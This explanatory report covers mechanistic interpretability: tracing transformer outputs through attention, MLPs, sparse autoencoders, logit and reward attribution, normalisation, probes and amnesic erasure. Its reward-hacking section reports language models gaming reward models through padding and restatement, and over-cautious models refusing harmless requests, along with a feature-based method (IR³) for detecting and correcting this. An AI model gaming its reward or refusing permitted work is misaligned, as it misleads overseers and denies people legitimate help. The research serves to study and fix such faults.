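# Tracing a neural network's output back to its internal representations

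## How a neural network arrives at an output

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. Each calculation produces a list of numbers called an activation, and some activations seem to carry information relevant to the output, such as which country a question concerns or how polite an answer is. Tracing an output back to its internal representations means working out which activations account for it, how much each contributes, and what they represent. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations, whereas behavioural research looks only at inputs and outputs.

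Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer can serve as a language model, which gives every possible next word a score. It can also serve as a reward model, which gives a finished answer a single score for quality. Developers use reward models to train language models. The two kinds of model can be identical up to their last step.

### One prompt through a transformer

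Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is roughly one token. A lookup table called the embedding then supplies a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers for the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At this stage the vector at the last position encodes little beyond the identity of the token "is" and nothing about France.

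The network keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer adds its result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another only through it. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

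Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block. At every position, a head multiplies the stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the position's query with the key of each position up to that point (it multiplies the vectors number by number and sums the results). The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses those weights to average the values, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream. All the heads in a layer work in parallel. Every other operation in a standard transformer works on one position at a time, so in the example only attention can bring information about France to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

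The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a non-linear function to each number, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The numbers in this longer list are the block's neurons. A second matrix then brings the list back to its original length. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLP blocks as often retrieving facts, so an MLP block whose input carries both "France" and "capital" might well be what adds "Paris". An experiment would be needed to determine whether that happens on this prompt, and in which of the many blocks.

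After the last layer, the stream at the final position is a plain sum:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the embedding of the last token, L is the number of layers, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer k added. To get from h to a prediction, a language model rescales it (a step named normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

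logits = W_U h

The logit, or raw score, of "Paris" is the dot product of its row with h. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which h is just e. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for example "Obama" after "Barack". In a full-sized model, the same direct path is still present as the term e in the sum. For the France prompt, this term can only favor the words that usually follow "is".

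A reward model takes in a prompt together with an answer, and in place of the unembedding matrix it has a single vector w. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the score as

r = w · h + b

where b is a constant. Developers train such a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and adjust it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher r. Some have moved on from this design. For tasks whose results are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* drops the single-number reward model and has the language model itself generate a judgement guided by a rubric. The verdict then comes out of ordinary logits, token by token.

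Some newer models replace the plain sum with variants. In a standard transformer, a layer F turns the stream x into x + F(x). DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams, X, and each layer turns them into BX + C F(AX). The network computes the mixing matrices A, B and C partly from the input. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a scheme in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopts a version that groups the outputs into blocks. For any given input, the final vector is still a weighted sum of the components' outputs, but the weights now depend on the input. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai et al., 2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

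### What there is to explain

The last vector fully determines the logits, or the reward, and is itself computed from many earlier states. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, so 7,808 heads write at every token position, and what each head writes depends on what earlier layers wrote. Tracing the answer "Paris" back means finding which of these states account for it and what they represent.

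Tracing an output to internal representations differs from several related tasks. Input attribution identifies the words in the prompt that most influence the output, but not how the network processes them. Training-data attribution traces the output to the documents from which the model learned. A model's written reasoning is itself an output, and it can omit much of the model's internal processing. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five under an instruction to "introspect deeply", its activations represented "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

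### Features and superposition

To interpret a network's internal state, researchers need units small enough to have a meaning. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with features instead, though they still argue over whether features improve on neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space (the space of all values an activation can take) that researchers treat as a single variable of the computation. This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and thought it premature to settle on one. For Barez and colleagues, a pattern of activity counts as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and makes a causal difference to behaviour that involves it.

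According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions. If d is the direction for France, then adding a multiple of d to an activation shifts the model's behaviour towards France, and the dot product of d with the activation measures how strongly France is present. An activation is then roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength. A classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is approximately the vector for "queen".

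The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, which covers all concepts, and a weak form, which covers only some. The weak form has good support, since simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations and adding a single direction can steer what a model does. The evidence against the strong form includes representations that only a non-linear function can read and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) places the hypothesis between two alternatives, that individual neurons hold the information and that the encoding may take any non-linear form. The choice among these views matters later in this report because most tools for reading and editing activations look only for directions.

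A space of 7,168 dimensions has room for only 7,168 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two.

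Features that share a space interfere less often when they are rarely active. Suppose five features are represented in a plane by equally spaced directions, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and about −0.81 along each of the far ones, where the correct value is 0. Subtracting a third from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all four errors, but also reduces the active feature's reading from 1 to about 0.67. If two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the reading is about 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the inactive direction between them. The same function then sets both active features to zero and leaves the inactive one positive. This seldom happens if features are rare enough.

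The experiment shows that networks can use superposition, but it is still a hypothesis that large language models do. Neurons that respond to several concepts fit this hypothesis well, although Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when a network has at least as many neurons as features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few features from a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock by training a second network to rewrite activations in that form. This is a sparse autoencoder. It approximates an activation x by

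x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ form its dictionary, which stays the same for all inputs and is commonly 2 to 16 times as large as the number of dimensions in x. The strengths f₁ to fₙ vary with the input, and on any one input nearly all of them are zero. An encoder computes them from x by a matrix multiplication followed by a non-linear function. In the standard version, training minimises

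‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

averaged over a large body of text. The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Left at that, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, so designers usually hold the length of each direction at one. The penalty also makes the strengths come out too low even for features that are clearly present. One variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

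The result is a list of unnamed directions. To name a feature, researchers, or increasingly automated pipelines, collect the passages that activate it most strongly and infer a concept from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that many of the resulting features may be illusory or play no causal part in the computation. If the features are real and do affect the computation, an output can be explained in terms of them. For example, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) attaches the reward head directly to the feature strengths, so the score is a function of features that a person can name.

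### Intervening on an activation

A feature can be active without the network using it, so researchers intervene to test whether it is used. They run the network on an input, replace a chosen activation with a value of their own, and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual. In notation simplified from Sutter and colleagues, f(x, h ← c) is the output on input x with the activation h held at c.

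The value c can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that the same activation takes on another input. The last option is called activation patching. In the running example, one could record a state while the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and insert it into the run on France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the state carried information that the network uses to tell the two countries apart. An intervention can also change only part of an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* swaps an activation's coordinates along two chosen directions and leaves the part perpendicular to both unchanged.

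One can now put four questions to any internal state.

1. What does it add to the output, when one writes the output as a sum?
2. What can one read from it, for instance by training a small classifier to predict the country from the activation?
3. What changes in the output if one replaces it?
4. What does it mean?

For the same state, the amount a part adds to the output can differ from the effect of replacing its activations. Nadaf compared these measures in two 32-layer reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers per model. Nadaf ranked the attention and MLP parts by how much they add to the score, and again by how far the score moves when their activations are swapped between the better and the worse answer. The rank correlation averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The rankings can differ because a part may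 add a large term that later parts would have compensated for if it were missing, or add almost nothing itself but produce information that a later layer uses.

A state can also contain information that doesn't affect the output. For example, the number of words in the prompt might be readable from the state at the last position, but the answer would still be "Paris" if that information were erased. Determining what a direction represents is harder than measuring its value or its effect on the output. Suppose a direction is strong whenever a text mentions France, and replacing its value with the one from the Italian prompt changes the answer to "Rome". Both results are consistent with the direction representing France, Paris, or French things in general.

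## Splitting a score into the contributions of its parts

A component's contribution is the term it adds to the output when one writes the output as a sum. For a reward model it follows from r = w · h + b, because h is itself a sum and one can take its dot product with w term by term:

r = w · e + w · a₁ + w · m₁ + … + w · a_L + w · m_L + b

Each term is a signed number. A model with 32 layers has 65 of them, one for the embedding and two for each layer, plus the constant b. For now, the formula omits the normalisation step before the head.

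Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, that w = (2, −1) and that b = 0. The embedding adds (0.1, 0), an attention block adds (0.5, 0.2) and an MLP block adds (0.3, −0.4). The contributions are then:

- embedding: 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0 = 0.2
- attention: 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8
- MLP: 2 × 0.3 − 1 × (−0.4) = 1.0

They add up to 2.0, the same score that the final vector h = (0.9, −0.2) gives. A component's contribution depends on how far it moves the stream along w, so a component that added (1, 2) would contribute nothing, although its vector is longer than any of the three.

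Contributions are measured relative to zero, which can be misleading. A block that adds the same vector on every input may make a large contribution without helping to explain why one answer scored higher than another. Researchers therefore often subtract one answer's contributions from the other's. This removes the constant b and anything a component adds equally to both scores.

### The same algebra for a token

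Direct logit attribution, which later papers usually credit to Elhage and colleagues, applies this decomposition to a language model. For the logit of "Paris", that token's row in the unembedding matrix replaces w. To explain why the model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome", one uses the difference between the two tokens' rows. Explaining this difference is generally more useful than explaining a single logit, because a component that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

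A head averages over earlier positions, so its contribution splits further into one term for each earlier token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this finer split to compare how much two parts of a prompt add to a token's logit. In the France example, the split would show how much a particular head adds to the logit of "Paris" from the position of "France".

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) fully decomposed a model's score on a small task. Their prompts list twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label (such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints), and end with an unlabeled sentence. In the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B, the correct label's log-probability exceeded the other's by an average margin of 0.68 nats, making it about twice as probable. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in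 the nine layers before those +0.14, and the late MLP blocks −0.11. The sum of the terms matched the model's actual margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

### From components to features

If a sparse autoencoder rewrites h as c + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ, the same step gives

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + … + fₙ(w · dₙ) + w · c + b

A feature's contribution is its strength times its alignment with w. The alignment is fixed for each feature, but the strength depends on the answer. In the two-dimensional example, if one feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 0.9, and another has direction (0, −1) and strength 0.2, their alignments are 2 and 1. They contribute 1.8 and 0.2, which again total 2.0.

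The formula above uses ≈ because autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and it omits the part of the error that lies along w. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the readout direction, rather than the activation, into features and reports the remainder as a separate term. In one example with a margin of 4.31 logits, the remainder was 0.09.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* removes the approximation by changing the model. It trains an autoencoder on activations from halfway up a Llama-3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in the hope of capturing whole statements. It then discards all the later layers and trains a reward head on the feature strengths. The score of the resulting model, SARM, is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times a learned weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, at most 192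 of which are active on any one answer.

GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activate them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, one for ethical considerations +0.00071, one for derogatory or offensive text −0.00083, and one for harmful advice −0.00088. A developer would want these signs. The names are less precise than the weights, though, and one of the passages listed for the ethics feature is a stock closing that invites further questions.

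The developers also picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. Part of this result was guaranteed, because changing a feature's weight cannot affect the score of an answer on which the feature is inactive. But the result also shows that the feature was active mostly where you would expect from its name.

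SARM also scored well on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks better answers above worse ones. It scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 8-billion-parameter model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4. Versions built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

### Looking for reward hacking

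In reward hacking, a language model trained against a reward model learns to raise its score through flaws in the scoring, for instance by padding its answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses feature contributions to find the features that the language model exploits.

The method needs only samples from the language model before and after training, not the original reward model. It trains a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the earlier model. In tests against five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. An autoencoder then splits the new network's last activation into features, which gives a list of each feature's contribution to an answer's score.

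The features with the largest contributions on hacked answers aren't necessarily the suspicious ones, because a feature for helpfulness may contribute a lot everywhere. Beigi and colleagues therefore compute

Hᵢ = (mean contribution on hacked answers − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

and flag a feature if its mean contribution on hacked answers is positive and Hᵢ exceeds 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question contributes 0.6 on hacked answers, against a usual 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its index is 2.5 and the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that contributes 1.5, against a usual 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of 0.2 and passes.

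For a model biased towards long answers, the method flagged 22 features, covering elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For an over-cautious model, it flagged 19, mostly stock refusals and hedging. The flagged contributions separated hacked from ordinary answers fairly well, ranking a randomly chosen hacked answer above a randomly chosen ordinary one 86 to 91% of the time. Beigi and colleagues retrained the over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged part of the reward. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while it refused harmful ones about as often as before.

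The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples that someone has already identified as hacked, so it helps an auditor more with explaining known kinds of hacking than with discovering new ones. The contributions it calculates are also contributions to the reconstructed reward. Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so an auditor cannot assume that the features match anything inside the reward model that the developers used.

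### When the weights depend on the prompt

So far w has been the same for every input. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model, ArmoRM, in which w varies with the prompt. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each rating rᵢ is a dot product of h with its own learned vector. A small network called the gate takes the model's activation at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one.

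Most of the ratings turned out to rise with verbosity, and a weighted average would have inherited that bias. The designers therefore subtract from each rating a multiple of the verbosity rating, chosen so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. The score is

R = g₁(x)(r₁ − λ₁r_verbose) + … + g₁₉(x)(r₁₉ − λ₁₉r_verbose)

where x is the prompt, gᵢ(x) are the gate's weights and λᵢ are the fixed corrections. The example code on the model's Hugging Face page multiplies out the gate and the corrections to get one final coefficient per objective. Because of the subtraction, the coefficient for verbosity can be negative even though no gate weight is.

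Suppose an answer has a corrected helpfulness rating of 0.8 and a corrected safety rating of 0.2, and we leave out the other objectives. On a maths problem the gate might give these ratings weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so safety contributes 0.02 to a score of 0.74. On a dangerous request the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, so the same safety rating contributes 0.16 to a score of 0.32. The contributions are exact in both cases, but explaining why safety has a given weight requires tracing a second computation, from the prompt through the gate. Comparing two answers to the same prompt is simpler, because the weights depend only on the prompt and so are the same for both answers.

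The flexible weighting did not reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first version of RewardBench, while the single-score model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. The labels on ArmoRM's objectives deserve some caution, however. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines these objectives and concludes that naming an objective doesn't establish that anyone can audit it.

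### How deep in the network a preference appears

Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows how the score builds. Nadaf did this for pairs of answers in two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork, which has an ordinary single-score head. The method is a reward-model counterpart of the logit lens, which translates a language model's intermediate states into words. At each layer, Nadaf computed the dot product of w with the stream so far for the better and the worse answer, and took the difference. Nadaf then recorded the first layer at which this gap reached half its final value, as a fraction of the network's depth.

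| What the pairs test | Depth in Skywork | Depth in ArmoRM | Final gap in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, the preference appears late regardless of what the pairs test. In ArmoRM, it appears earlier, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to the multi-objective design, but small final gaps could explain at least part of the difference. In ArmoRM, the preference appears earlier when the final gap is smaller, and a temporary fluctuation in an early layer can easily reach half of a small gap. The ArmoRM figures also use the plain average of the 19 objective vectors instead of the gated combination, so they describe a score that the model doesn't output.

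Even when the depth is late, earlier layers may have already worked out which answer is better and stored the result in directions orthogonal to w, which this measurement cannot detect.

### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale h before passing it to the head. A common version divides h by its root mean square, ρ, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which one can fold into w. The score becomes w · h / ρ + b, and each contribution becomes w · (what the component added) / ρ. The contributions and b still add up exactly to the score. But ρ depends on all the components together, so removing one changes the contributions of all the others.

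In the two-dimensional example, ρ is about 0.65 and the score rises from 2.0 to 3.07. With ρ fixed, the MLP block contributes 1.53. Removing the block's output from h lowers ρ to 0.45 and the score to 2.24, a drop of only 0.83.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They compared each head's contribution at fixed scale with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true change. They then fine-tuned the model to use a constant instead of the varying scale, which reduced the error to zero but made the model's predictions slightly less accurate.

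Errors of this size don't necessarily change the overall conclusions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the two kinds of measurement for a handful of neurons and found that the results differed only in magnitude. The error is worse when a component lengthens the stream without changing its direction. If a further layer in the example added another (0.9, −0.2), h would double in length and the new layer would get half of the total contribution, even though the score wouldn't change.

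Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, met this problem in a video classifier and replaced w with a direction that accounts for the rescaling. In effect, each block's contribution becomes the change in the normalised score as its output joins the stream. These changes also add up to the total, but they can look very different:

| Component | Without normalisation | With ρ fixed at its final value | As each output joins the stream |
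|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.31 | 2.83 |
| Attention | 0.8 | 1.23 | −0.59 |
| MLP | 1.0 | 1.53 | 0.83 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

The attention block's contribution to the score is positive under one rule and negative under the other. Both columns add up correctly, so anyone who reports a contribution has to state which rule they used.

### Terms that cancel and terms that relay

A large contribution can have no net effect because later components remove it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector into the stream, and six heads in the third layer write roughly its negative, which removes about 90% of it. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When the researchers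 fed that head unrelated text, its contribution stayed the same. The large contributions of other heads on the same prompts changed a great deal, as expected if those heads were responding to the prompt.

Cancellation also makes small totals ambiguous. Contributions of +3 and −3 sum to zero, and so do two contributions of zero. Trędowicz and colleagues tell these apart by dividing the absolute value of the sum by the sum of the absolute values, which gives 1 when all the terms have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely.

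Even without cancellation, a contribution identifies only the component that wrote the final term, and that component may just have passed on information from an earlier one. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, heads in layers 21 to 29 find the examples that match the new sentence and collect their labels. Heads in the last six layers read the result and write most of the logit. When the researchers flipped the class, the margin moved 1.33 nats towards the other label. The last six layers' heads contributed 1.12 nats and the earlier heads only 0.36, partly offset by the late MLP blocks. Passing on earlier results may also explain why the final MLP block in Nadaf's reward models is among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. It is one reason why contributions can fail to predict the effect of replacing a component.

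### The choice of units

The algebra works for any way of splitting h into parts. The example score of 2.0 is 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 by component and 1.8 + 0.2 by feature, and a different dictionary of features would give another list. The choice of grouping also affects whether the answer appears to have one clear source. In the labelling task, a single band of six layers accounts for nearly the whole margin, which suggests a compact mechanism. Yet no single head in the model contributes more than 0.2 nats, and it takes 14 heads to account for half of the swing between labels and 46 for 80%.

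## Testing what information an internal state carries

A component's contribution is the dot product of its output with a vector w that the model uses to produce its score. A researcher can also train a new vector and check whether its dot product with an activation tracks a property, such as whether a statement is a lie. A small classifier of this kind is called a probe. A property is decodable from an activation if a probe can predict it from that activation on inputs the probe wasn't trained on.

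The usual choice is a linear probe. For a property with k possible values, it computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the activation, A is a matrix with one row for each value, b is a list of k constants, and p gives each value a probability. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to a single direction w and a constant b. The probability of "yes" is then σ(w · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

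To train the probe, researchers run the network on labelled inputs and record h each time. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust only A and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct value). They then test the probe on new inputs and compare its accuracy with the score from always guessing the most common value, because 90% accuracy means little if 86% of cases have the same value. For yes-or-no properties, many report the AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

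### What a high score supports

A high score might support any of three claims about a property P:

- The activation carries information about P.
- It carries this information in a form that is easy to use.
- The network uses the information to produce its output.

Showing that an activation contains some information is a weak result. As Hewitt and Liang noted in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A linear probe supports the stronger claim that the information lies along a direction. Attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they could pick up such information in one step, but the probe doesn't show whether they do.

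The argument from "a probe can read P" to "the model relies on P" needs several premises:

1. A probe predicts P from h accurately on new inputs.
2. The network worked out P and stored it in h, so the probe did not have to work it out for itself.
3. The probe responds to P and not to something that merely accompanied P in its training data.
4. Later parts of the network read this information from h.
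5. What they read makes a difference to the output.

The probe's score establishes only the first premise. Each of the others can be false while the score stays high.

### Did the network or the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. Probes could predict each word's part of speech from its activations with about 97% accuracy. To find out how much of this accuracy came from the probes' own learning, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

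| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising random labels, so its high accuracy was weak evidence of what ELMo's representations encode. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences also reduced memorisation, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not.

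Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may exist only because word identity is easier to read there.

Later work questioned the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task is unlike natural language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to solve it is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which suggested low selectivity, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Contrary to the control's assumption, activations do carry information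 about the random labels, because the labels depend on word identity, which activations carry. A high control score may therefore not be due entirely to the probe.

Other proposals measure a probe's complexity directly. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for treating accuracy and complexity as a trade-off, because a researcher can game either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the probe together with the labels it predicts. A probe that memorises its answers scores badly because those answers take many bits to describe.

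Researchers still use control tasks, which they tailor to the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Since earlier states succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

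### Information that the task never needed

Even if the network does store P, it may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained another set on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense on separate sentences.

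In one typical design, a probe for tense scored 82.8% on a network that had no use for tense and 82.9% on the comparison network. Guessing would score 50%. The probe could not have memorised the verbs, because none of the relevant words appeared in both its training and test data.

Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. They also built a toy task, judging whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, but networks with smaller activations retained less of this irrelevant information.

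These networks were small and of a kind that transformers have since replaced, so the percentages are of historical interest. But the experiments show that information can be decodable from a network's internal state without being needed for its output. Assuming that decodable information is needed is probably even riskier with large language models. Almost any property of a text helps to predict some next word, so training encourages a model to represent far more than any one answer depends on.

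### Erasing what the probe reads

A more direct test removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by removing the directions that linear probes rely on. If w has length one, then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

has no component along w and is otherwise unchanged. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), for example, w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is 0. A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so the procedure trains probe after probe and removes each one's directions until a new linear probe can barely beat guessing.

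Any damage to an activation may worsen the model's performance, whatever information it removes. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if erasing it worsened performance more than the random removal did. They tested BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. With the target word visible and nothing erased, BERT identified it about 94% of the time.

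| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
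| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Part-of-speech information was very important to performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance, although a sample of six is large enough to detect only a strong correlation.

Decodability was also a poor guide to which layers of BERT use a property. With the target word hidden, erasing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Erasing it mainly affected function words: accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

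Erasure can remove more than the intended property. A probe may rely on anything that correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, and the procedure then deletes that too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasure had destroyed other information too. In the test with hidden words, the procedure removed 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. This left no information, and accuracy fell to 4.67%, the same as with random removal.

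Erasure can also remove too little. It only prevents linear probes from reading the property, so later layers may recover it from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. If behaviour doesn't change after an erasure, the network may not use the property, or it may have reconstructed it.

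More precise methods reduce the first problem. A linear probe trained in the usual way can beat guessing only if the average activation differs between the property's values, so making those averages equal is enough to stop it. For a yes-or-no property, this means removing a single direction. Mean projection does this, and a related method, LEACE, does it with the smallest possible change to the activations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both with the original procedure on three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more harm than the original procedure, which by Elazar and colleagues' criterion means there is no evidence that the model uses the property. This never happened with the newer methods. The table above is therefore better evidence that probe accuracy and use can differ than evidence of how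 much BERT depends on each property.

### Editing a board inside a network

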